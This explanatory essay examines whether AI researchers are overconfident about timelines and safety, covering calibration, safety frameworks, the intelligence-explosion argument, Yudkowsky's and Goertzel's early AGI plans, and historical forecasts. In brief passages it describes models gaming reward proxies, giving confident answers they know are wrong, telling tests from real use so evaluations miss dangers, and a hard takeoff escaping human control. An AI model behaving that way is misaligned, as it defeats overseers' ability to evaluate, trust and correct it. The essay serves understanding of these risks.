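# Overconfidence among AI researchers about timing and safety, and the risk of rapid unplanned development

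## What it means for AI researchers to be overconfident

AI researchers have been making public forecasts of when artificial intelligence will arrive since the 1950s. For decades, critics faulted them for predicting thinking machines within a generation, because the machines did not come. A newer criticism is about safety. It concerns researchers who expect human-level AI soon, meaning a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Critics say these researchers underestimate how hard such a system is to make safe, and that pressure for results weakens safety work while they are building it. The critics conclude that a fast advance would lead to rapid unplanned development, in which capability grows faster than the researchers foresaw and the safeguards meant for that level are still unfinished.

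Each part of this concern has serious backers. Yudkowsky (2006), a writer on AI risk, opened his chapter on AI in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* by warning that "people conclude too early that they understand it". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, say that the pace of development can push developers to put speed before risk management. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the world is not sufficiently prepared for a sudden acceleration. But Yudkowsky was writing about understanding, Bengio's group about incentives and Chan's group about speed, so connecting their claims requires a separate argument.

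The claim that overconfidence leads to rapid unplanned development also has a difficulty. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years should be the least surprised by a fast advance. The claim holds only if such a person can be right about the date but wrong about the safety problem, or right about both but too rushed to act.

### How developers build a model and test it

The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier laboratories. Their models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. During training, developers run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Engineers do not write the rules that the finished model follows,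 and researchers still understand its inner workings poorly.

Further training then makes the raw model useful. In reinforcement learning, one of the main methods, the model attempts a task many times and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts. This suits mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer immediately. But the score is only a proxy for what the developers want, and a model can raise its score in ways nobody anticipated.

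Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, gives an example of failure in which a system offers confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although the system in some sense knows they are wrong. The paper adds that supervision gets harder the further a system's abilities exceed its supervisor's. A method that works on today's models may therefore fail on later ones.

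Developers use evaluations, run before or after release, to test what a model can do or how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. They also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

A safety framework is a laboratory's published set of rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. In the version that Shah and colleagues describe, developers name a capability at which serious misuse becomes possible, tie it to a score on a set of tests, and prepare safeguards according to a forecast of when a model will reach that score. Because their preparation depends on this forecast, developers who are careful about safety can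 still make a safety error by getting the date wrong.

### Overconfidence, calibration and a scored example

Overconfidence means holding a belief with more certainty than one's evidence or past accuracy supports. Psychologists have used the word for several different things, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates into overestimation (thinking one performed better than one did), overplacement (wrongly thinking oneself better than others) and overprecision (being too sure that one's belief is accurate). A laboratory that overrates its own safeguards is overestimating. A researcher who is sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2027 and 2029, on evidence that would support a range of decades, is overprecise. Overprecision is the most persistent kind in experiments. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges contain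 it less than half the time.

People can overestimate their performance even when they reason well. In Moore and Healy's model, a person leaving a quiz has a prior expectation of her score and a noisy impression of how it went, and she sensibly estimates a score between the two. Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, scored 2, and has an accurate impression of how she did. If she gives each source equal weight, she estimates 3.5, which is too high. The noisier the impression, the closer her estimate stays to her expectation. If alignment is harder than the engineering problems researchers are used to, and evaluations give only a noisy measure of progress on it, the same model predicts that researchers will overrate their progress. This is an extrapolation from quizzes, and there is reason not to push it far. The same work finds that on hard tasks people also tend to rate themselves below others,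 which does not fit a laboratory that thinks itself uniquely careful.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 90% likely, about nine in ten come true. A standard way to score forecasts is due to a meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its usual modern form the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Brier's own version adds up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", and so gives figures twice as large.)

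Take two researchers who each predict that a model will pass some test by December, one at 90% and the other at 60%. The model fails. The first pays 0.9² = 0.81 and the second 0.6² = 0.36. It is tempting to call the first one overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated person who says 90% is wrong one time in ten, and this may have been the time. Only a series can tell. The averages over ten such forecasts look like this:

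| Stated probability | Events that happened, out of ten | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 6 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 6 | 0.33 |

The top-row forecaster's miss was penalized more heavily than any in the middle row, but the top-row forecaster still has a much better record. The bottom-row forecaster is overconfident and would have done better by saying 60% every time. The bottom-row forecaster is four times as likely as the top-row one to miss on any given forecast (40% against 10%), so a single miss is some evidence of overconfidence, but far from conclusive. It should raise a one-in-five suspicion of overconfidence to about even odds.

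Real forecasts can show the bottom-row pattern. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain followed only about half the time when the forecaster had put its chance at 80% or more. He also pointed out that calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. A forecaster who quotes the long-run average every day can be well calibrated without showing which days are more likely to be wet.

This method is hard to apply to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because that happens at most once. People can score many smaller forecasts, about test results, release dates or whether a safeguard will hold, if somebody wrote down a probability beforehand. Without those scores, it is easy to call researchers overconfident when they are only wrong. A researcher may hold a mistaken view of how alignment works quite tentatively, and becoming less confident would not correct the mistake.

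### Four beliefs that people run together

Anyone who calls AI researchers overconfident has to say which of their beliefs is overconfident. Arguments about AI often bring together beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, whether present safeguards work, and how much AI already speeds up research.

A person's forecast of the arrival date is called a timeline. Several pressures on timelines have no direct connection with safety. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the case that people who are hopeful about AI progress are likelier to enter the field, so that its experts as a group probably expect human-level AI too soon, perhaps by decades. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blames habits of thought, such as treating each success at a narrow task as a step along a continuous road to general intelligence. Armstrong, Sotala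 and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) drew from their study of famous AI predictions the lesson that experts are generally overconfident and should state more uncertainty. None of this shows that the same experts misjudge safety. Nor does a short timeline have to be a confident one: Shah and colleagues call themselves highly uncertain and merely find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. (Their bar is higher than "human-level" as defined above: a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

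Beliefs about the difficulty of alignment are the hardest of the four to check because they concern systems that nobody has built. Someone certain that alignment will fail may be as overprecise as someone certain that it will be easy.

Whether present safeguards work is a separate question, and one that is easier to test. Google DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence. The first is to train the model to be aligned. The second, in case that fails, is to limit the model's access and monitor it as a security team would monitor an untrusted insider. A researcher can therefore think alignment is unsolved and still trust the monitoring. Developers test such safeguards by attacking them, but a failed attack is only limited evidence that they work, because a real adversary may try harder than the testers did.

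The remaining belief is about speed-up, meaning how many times faster work gets done with AI than without it. Speed-up matters because of a feedback loop: AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, which improves the research further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that some version of this loop already operates and that there is still no commonly agreed measure of how far AI has automated AI research. Impressions of speed-up can be misleading. If AI reduced half of a project's working time to nothing and left the other half unchanged, the project would go only twice as fast, even if the people working on it were astonished by the automated half.

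If AI did all AI research, whether progress would keep accelerating would depend on what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, written *r*. Better AI would amount to a larger research workforce, but each further discovery would also be harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress fades. At exactly 1 progress holds steady, and above 1 it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with wide uncertainty. They also list other factors that limit acceleration, including limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more. They judged that by September 2026 the gains from automation had not reached the threshold for runaway acceleration, but were probably approaching it.

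### Why the direction of a timing error matters

Expecting AI too early wastes effort and credibility. Mitchell describes a cycle in which a breakthrough brings bold predictions and money, progress stalls, and then funding and jobs disappear. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, advisers told her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Expecting AI too early can also skew safety research. Shah and colleagues say that some approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. Because timelines may be short, they concentrate on measures that developers can quickly apply to current models. If human-level AI turns out to be thirty years away, that choice will have favoured quick methods over more robust ones. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early can entrench rules that do not work.

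Developers who expect AI too late will not have safeguards ready when they are needed, and neither will those who get the date roughly right but underestimate the pace. A developer may correctly expect human-level AI in 2032 but imagine gradual progress, with a year to respond between one worrying ability and the next. If the feedback loop packs several years of progress into a few months, the developer will not have that year. Chan and colleagues point out that some defences cannot be sped up as much as the threat: AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time.

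Wrongly expecting fast AI progress and wrongly ruling it out probably do very unequal amounts of harm. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the harm exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If preparing safeguards early costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20, it is worth doing at any probability above 5%. A developer who lowers their estimate of the chance of a fast advance from 50% to 30% should therefore still prepare. One who estimates 3% when the evidence supports 10% will skip a precaution that was worth taking. On these numbers, the dangerous kind of overconfidence is being too sure that AI will *not* come soon or fast, which is nearly the opposite of the error AI researchers are famous for. This calculation assumes that the precaution works and that whoever pays for it also bears the loss. A company that pays for a delay while the public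 bears most of the risk faces a different ratio of cost to loss.

### What would count as evidence

A survey showing that researchers with short timelines worry less about safety would give some support to the first part of the claim, but the less worried group could be right. Better evidence would compare their safety predictions with outcomes. For example, they might predict that a test would catch some behaviour or that a safeguard would hold, and be wrong more often than their stated confidence implied. The claim would be weaker if researchers with short timelines worried at least as much as their colleagues, or if their safety predictions were as accurate as they expected.

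Documents can help show whether pressure erodes safety work. Signs that it does include shorter test periods, staff or computing power that a company promised to safety but did not deliver, and rules that it loosened just as a model approached their limits. The company's reasons at the time matter a good deal, since it may have dropped a rule because it learned the rule was useless. Delaying or withholding a product when this visibly hurts the company is evidence against erosion. Competition is the main alternative to overconfidence as an explanation, since a laboratory with perfectly calibrated beliefs might still cut its testing to keep a less careful rival from releasing first. The two explanations differ in what developers would do if they learned the true risk. Overconfident developers would change course, so scored forecasts and outside testers could help them, while developers caught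 in a race might carry on until some rule bound their rivals as well.

Identifying rapid unplanned development requires comparing what developers forecast, when the capability appeared, and what state the safeguards were in at that time. A fast advance that developers foresaw and prepared for does not qualify, and neither does a slow advance without safeguards, which is ordinary neglect. The fear would be weaker if safeguards were regularly ready before models reached the level that required them, or if AI sped up defensive work as much as it sped up threats, which Chan and colleagues think possible in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. Near misses will be the hardest cases to interpret, because a laboratory that catches an unforeseen failure in time has forecast wrongly but had a safeguard that worked.

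## Two researchers who planned to build human-level AI: Yudkowsky and Goertzel

Much of the evidence that AI researchers are overconfident comes from a handful of people who set out around 2000 to build human-level AI. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel, left detailed accounts of their thinking. Each thought success was possible within about ten years, and for a time both worked with the same small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute. They used "singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than human, and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a machine with broad, human-like abilities.

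### A plan with a deadline

As a teenager, Yudkowsky read a sentence by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge about a point in history beyond which people could no longer understand the world. He recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996 he announced an essay, *Staring Into the Singularity*, with the motto "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996). The essay contained a calculation that put the Singularity in 2021, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*.

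Three years later, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a detailed plan in *The Plan to Singularity*. He proposed a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could repeatedly redesign itself, using the intelligence gained from each redesign to make a better one, until it surpassed humans. Volunteers would write the core software and give it away. Companies would use early versions to find errors in their own programs, and the resulting industry would pay for improvements. He guessed that the project could start with about $100,000, with one programmer writing a new programming language while he wrote the AI himself.

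Yudkowsky's target for building AI was 2010, or preferably 2005, though he did not present this as the most likely date. Without a special effort, he expected AI in 2020. But he expected nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) by about 2010, and he thought that nanotechnological weapons would then destroy the world, so AI had to come first. He wrote that this deadline left no room to be picky "about what kind of Singularity we get". He had no investors or product, and his urgency came from his fear of nanotechnology.

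The fear rested on his forecast that nanotechnology had a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. He then moved his central estimate earlier, but the technology did not arrive. A miss like this is ten times as likely if the right probability was 50% than if it was 95%. For a single forecast, that is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence, and this forecast was the reason he hurried.

He became bolder about AI itself. In a message of January 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) answered a correspondent who remembered his date for the singularity moving from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008. He replied that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 was so far past the expected date that one could rely on the singularity coming before then. He said he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor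 of a thousand or more, on the theory that the brain needs so many neurons mainly because each one is slow. The date also moved because he had started asking by when he would need to act, which naturally gives an earlier date but isn't evidence that the singularity will come sooner.

He was wrong about the method as well as the date. In 1999 he expected a huge amount of original, hand-designed code, and he rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. Today's frontier models are much closer to what he rejected. Yet he had written that his plan did not depend on anyone finding further genius, because the ideas he already had were sufficient. (He added that he would surely laugh at this in five years.)

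### Why he thought the machine would be good

In the 1999 plan, the AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". Yudkowsky saw no need to choose its values, because he believed that any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover the right ones. He later reconstructed his argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do, and one should act as though life has a meaning. Since people have never agreed on what it is, they need a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the human, to find out. By this reasoning, anyone who objected that the machine would wipe out humanity had to believe either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine was not wrong either.

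Yudkowsky's mistake was to assign a value of zero to the case where the machine finds no moral truth. Even if no moral truth exists that would compel every possible mind, people would still want to stay alive, and their deaths would still be a loss to them. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine that discovers moral truth is worth 10, and one that finds none and kills everybody is worth minus 100. If the bad case counts as zero, any chance of success, however small, justifies building the machine. If it counts as minus 100, the chance of success has to be above about 91%. By using zero, Yudkowsky removed the safety problem from his calculation without learning anything about how such a machine would behave.

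Yudkowsky wrote in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) that his doubts began in 2000 with a problem that seemed minor. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, was presumably one of them. Yudkowsky set out to design a fallback morality in case the machine found none of its own. For the first time, he had to think about how a programmer would put moral goals into a machine, and over the following years he realized how hard that was.

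But he did not stop his project. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he looked back at his 1997 proposals only in late 2002 and concluded that, as far as they made sense at all, they would have ended in catastrophe. He gave two reasons for continuing so long. In his circle, people lost standing if they admitted they were not ready to write code. And although his arguments allowed for a fundamental mistake, he had never really believed that one could happen. He suspected that other AGI researchers, too, could vividly imagine a rival beating them or their money running out, but not a disaster of their own making. From then on, his rule was to go no further until he positively knew it was safe.

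Yudkowsky's account carries some weight because people rarely describe their own errors so harshly. But he wrote it from memory six years later, to teach a lesson, and he said he did not trust his reconstruction of the old arguments. The 1999 plan supports what he wrote about the hurry and the lack of concern about what kind of machine would result. He only guessed at what other researchers felt, and admitted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Goertzel disputed the part about standing, pointing out that many academics work on the theory of AI because they don't yet know enough to build it.

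### From one man's mistake to a general argument

Yudkowsky turned the lesson into a general argument in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. He warned that people conclude too early that they understand AI, and supported the warning with a comparison to astronomy. Making a star out of hydrogen is also difficult, but astronomers aren't known for promising to make stars and then failing. He concluded that the difficulty of AI cannot explain the field's broken promises, and that something about intelligence must make it unusually easy for people to think they understand it.

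The chapter also contains a story, possibly apocryphal, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network also correctly classified photographs they had held back for testing. It failed in use because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather. The researchers in the story had the right goal and tested the network, but they still misjudged what it had learned.

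This argument applies no matter when a researcher expects human-level AI, because someone who thinks it is a century away can misread a neural network just as badly.

### Goertzel's case for building first

Goertzel ran an AGI company, Novamente, and founded a series of AGI conferences. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", with the condition "if we really, really try". Two years later Novamente and the Singularity Institute paid for the start of OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and he took the title of director of research at the institute. When the ten years ended in 2016, OpenCog was still a research project and far from human level. The condition makes the forecast hard to score, since a defender can always say that people did not really try. Yudkowsky's 2010 target has the same weakness, because it depended on a large effort that nobody made.

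The institute eventually dropped OpenCog, and some of its sympathizers told Goertzel that they hoped he would fail, because success would kill everyone. He replied in October 2010 with the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, which IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, also published. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel had not found a clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together from four premises:

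- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are so complex and fragile that a machine with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning self-improvement so fast that people have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably safe design will probably lead to a machine with no respect for human life.

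He agreed that the premises led to the conclusion. He found the first premise plausible but was far from convinced of it, and he doubted the others. Human values have changed throughout history, which he took as a sign that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual. He did not claim to know what would follow a takeoff from a system that seemed friendly. He thought it probably depended on features of the system that researchers would identify by experimenting with early ones.

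He did not believe that proof was a workable alternative either. A proof about a computer program applies to the real world only under assumptions about physics, and physicists revise those assumptions. Nobody knows how to state "safety" precisely enough to prove a theorem about it. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design that might allow a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. People grasp values largely through experience, and he thought a machine would learn them best by dealing with people.

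Goertzel therefore wanted researchers to build modest systems first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics along with their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide, knowing far more than it did in 2010, whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He thought waiting would also do harm, since people were dying every day of diseases that advanced AI might cure. He accepted that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, and he worried especially about malicious people getting hold of early systems. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he and the institute's director agreed, among other things, that humanity was on a risky course, but they disagreed about whether disaster was the default outcome.

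Part of his case has proved right. Developers found out that models can tell tests from real use by studying actual models, which nobody could have done in 2002. A safety theory designed for Yudkowsky's hand-written seed AI would have been little use for neural networks. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had raised a similar objection in the 2008 comments. He told Yudkowsky that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and would take so long that somebody else would build the first powerful AGI.

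### Where learning by building can fail

Yudkowsky answered Legg that safety could not be added to a finished AGI as a module. He saw building a safe AGI as the same problem as building any AGI, but with the unstable solutions ruled out. If he was right, years of work on an unsafe design might teach its builders little about a safe one. Legg replied that a small group working on a harder version of the problem, with fewer methods open to it, would probably not affect the future at all. Both could be right, since extreme caution may be necessary and still let a less careful group build AGI first.

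A more basic difficulty with Goertzel's plan is that experiments are a good way to learn only when the failures are survivable and the early systems resemble the later ones in the respects that matter. A robot butler that behaves well because it cannot do otherwise provides little evidence about how a more capable system would behave. Goertzel saw that a hard takeoff from an early system would ruin his plan, but he did not believe one would happen at that stage. The safety of his approach therefore depends on a forecast about the pace of progress, and he admitted that he could not confidently estimate the odds of a takeoff.

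He also argued that showing that something is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. The distinction matters most when a precaution is burdensome, and this one was extremely burdensome. The institute's supporters wanted him to stop building until he had a proof that he thought nobody could ever produce. A reasonable person could reject that demand and still accept a lot of testing and delay.

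The last step of the plan is the weakest. Goertzel wanted humanity to decide after the experiments whether to pause, but in the same essay he wrote that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. If he was right, humanity would not pause even if the experiments showed that it should. Better evidence might make agreement easier, but he did not explain how it would restrain the malicious people he was worried about.

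### How far two cases go

By the middle of the 2010s, the dispute had moved from mailing lists and blogs into academic journals. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed proposed remedies, including actions by society, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and designs meant to make an AGI safe from within. Yudkowsky's remedy was of the last kind, while Goertzel's relied on society to make the right decision in time. The survey placed the worry about AGI builders in a larger debate, but it did not measure how often builders are overconfident.

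Two men are too few to show how common their attitudes were, particularly two who knew each other, worked with the same institute and are famous partly because their stories are instructive. Surveys of participants at AGI conferences are a better guide. Even one man's record is hard to sample fairly. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argues that Yudkowsky has held some dramatic and overconfident belief about technology at each stage of his career, from imminent nanotechnology to his later near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. Its author later conceded that the examples were the first that had come to mind and might well be a biased sample. One commenter objected that anybody who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, but agreed that there is a good case for calling Yudkowsky overconfident. If that is right, he may have corrected his error about safety by adopting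 an opposite view that he holds too firmly.

The evidence that Goertzel was overconfident concerns timing. He is a doubtful example of overconfidence about safety, because his view remains untested until someone builds the kind of system he was arguing about, and he stated much of it tentatively. He refused to stop largely because he had a different estimate of what would be lost by stopping.

Yudkowsky before 2002 fits the claim better, since he was wrong about the date and, by his own later judgement, badly wrong about safety. He got the date wrong because he overrated his technical ideas, but he got safety wrong because of a view in moral philosophy that he could have held with any timeline. His fear of nanotechnology linked the two errors by giving him a reason to hurry past the gaps in his reasoning. He still noticed one of those gaps in 2000, when he began to doubt that the machine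 would be good, but in January 2001 he was still telling people that the singularity would come sooner than he had thought.

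## How predictions about AI timing have turned out

Yudkowsky and Goertzel were outsiders when they made their forecasts, but some of the founders of AI research had made similar mistakes forty years earlier. Writers still quote the founders' forecasts as proof that AI researchers always expect too much too soon. Only some of these quotations accurately represent the originals.

### What the founders predicted

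On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a talk at an operations research conference in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, his partner in writing some of the first AI programs, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. They also predicted that critics would accept music written by a computer as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

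Only the chess prediction is easy to score. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts that IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so chess took forty years instead of ten. Whether the predictions about theorems and music came true depends on who decides what is "important" and which critics count. Simon told his audience that his assertions were very strong and that working examples were still very few. He was therefore much surer than his evidence justified, although he gave no probabilities that would show by how much.

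Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), a former director of the Singularity Institute who checked many early forecasts against their sources, traced it to a 1960 essay, though many writers date it to 1965. Simon also argued there that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, meaning the jobs at which machines beat them by the least. Suppose a machine can file 100 letters or mend 2 fences in an hour, and a person can file 10 letters or mend 1 fence. The machine is better at both, but it could file 50 letters in the time it takes to mend a fence, while the person could file only 10 in the time they take to mend one. It therefore makes sense to leave the fences to the person.

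Simon does seem to have been predicting human-level AI, although Muehlhauser takes this context as a reason to doubt it. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have work even if machines could do everything, and Simon stated the technical claim separately and without qualification. That claim turned out to be wrong, but his economic forecast did much better. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the essay's picture of how people and machines would divide work in 1985 holds up remarkably well.

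Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline passed in the 1990s, and the forecast counts against him because he published it himself. In 1970, Brad Darrach of *Life* magazine quoted him making a much more extreme forecast, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was describing, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the Moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The quotation is too doubtful to use. Minsky later recalled that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who put the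 arrival of an intelligent machine between four and four hundred years away. But the earliest source Muehlhauser found for this is from 1981, so Minsky may have been remembering himself as more cautious than he was.

The mathematician I. J. Good is a clearer case of overprecision because he said how far off he might be. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1970 he had moved to 1994, plus or minus ten years, for a machine far better than any human at all intellectual work. Both ranges passed without the machines he predicted.

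The same person can also look like an enthusiast or a sceptic depending on which quotation is chosen. Mitchell quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, saying in 1961 that he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser counts Shannon among the sceptics and quotes him from a panel that same year, where Shannon said that computers worked very differently from brains and that recognizing patterns might require a new type of machine.

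Surveys are harder to cherry-pick than individual predictions. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Confident optimists like Simon were therefore a minority, but nearly six in ten of the group expected such machines by 2022, which was too early.

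Muehlhauser places the peak of optimism about AI between 1956 and 1973, and reports that a search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Investors were excited again in the early 1980s, but mostly about "expert systems", narrow programs that copied a specialist's decisions. AI researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn each other about overselling.

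### Counting predictions

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in this collection. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance. This made the predictions comparable but removed what forecasters had said about their uncertainty. The resulting data can therefore show how often forecasters were wrong and how much they disagreed, but not whether they were overconfident.

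Predictions of when AI would arrive often differed by fifty years or more. The most common answer was 16 to 25 years ahead, given in 21 of 62 predictions by "experts" (34%) and 13 of 33 by others (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. One popular explanation is that forecasters choose such a date because it is close enough to make their work seem important but far enough away that they won't be embarrassed during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence of such a habit. They rejected the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

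Predicted dates for human-level AI are hard to trust because the forecasters never quickly find out whether they were right. Experts need that feedback to judge well. Many forecasters also calculated when computers would match the brain's processing power and assumed that AI would follow. They rarely argued that no new idea was needed, though new ideas are harder to predict than steady engineering progress.

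The study's most striking conclusion, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rested on a misread spreadsheet. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, and Armstrong and Sotala agree, the study used a column that recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not who they were. "Expert authority" in that column meant roughly that the prediction relied on expert intuition without further argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups, Goertzel counted as a non-expert, and Darrach, the *Life* reporter, counted as an expert.

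Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but they fit the idea that optimists are more likely to enter the field. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one version of the collection came from the field's founders, from a group of 1990s futurists that included Yudkowsky, and from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The cluster around twenty years may partly reflect the habits of this small circle.

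### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell explains the early failures by four mistaken assumptions about intelligence.

Melanie Mitchell first questions the assumption that narrow successes lead continuously to general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Many of AI's founders thought that the principles behind great chess would turn out to be the principles behind all thought, but when Deep Blue won at chess, it could do nothing else.

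People also assume that what is easy for them will be easy for a machine. Recognizing a face seems simple because we don't notice the work our brains do. Simon thought that everything interesting in thinking took longer than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognize one's mother. Researchers later found it much harder to build machines that could see and walk than machines that could play draughts.

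The third fallacy is to take a name as evidence of an ability. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that colleagues would label part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell says the names of tests can mislead in the same way, because a model can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by learning statistical shortcuts in the questions, without being able to read as people do.

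Lastly, she questions the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain and that a machine could have it without a body.

These fallacies plausibly explain why Simon and Minsky expected too much. But all four would make people expect AI too soon, so they cannot explain forecasts that predicted advances too late. The continuum fallacy has also become harder to apply since Mitchell wrote in 2021, because some narrow steps have led to broader abilities. Models trained mainly to continue text can also write programs and solve mathematical problems.

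### Asking the same researchers twice

Different people answer each survey, so a change in the average forecast may not mean that anyone changed their mind. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted all 352 researchers who had answered a 2016 survey, and could match the answers of 49 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). In 2016, these 49 as a group had given a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062. In 2019, they gave the same chance for 2076. The 14-year shift is large, but with so few people it is not statistically significant and could be chance.

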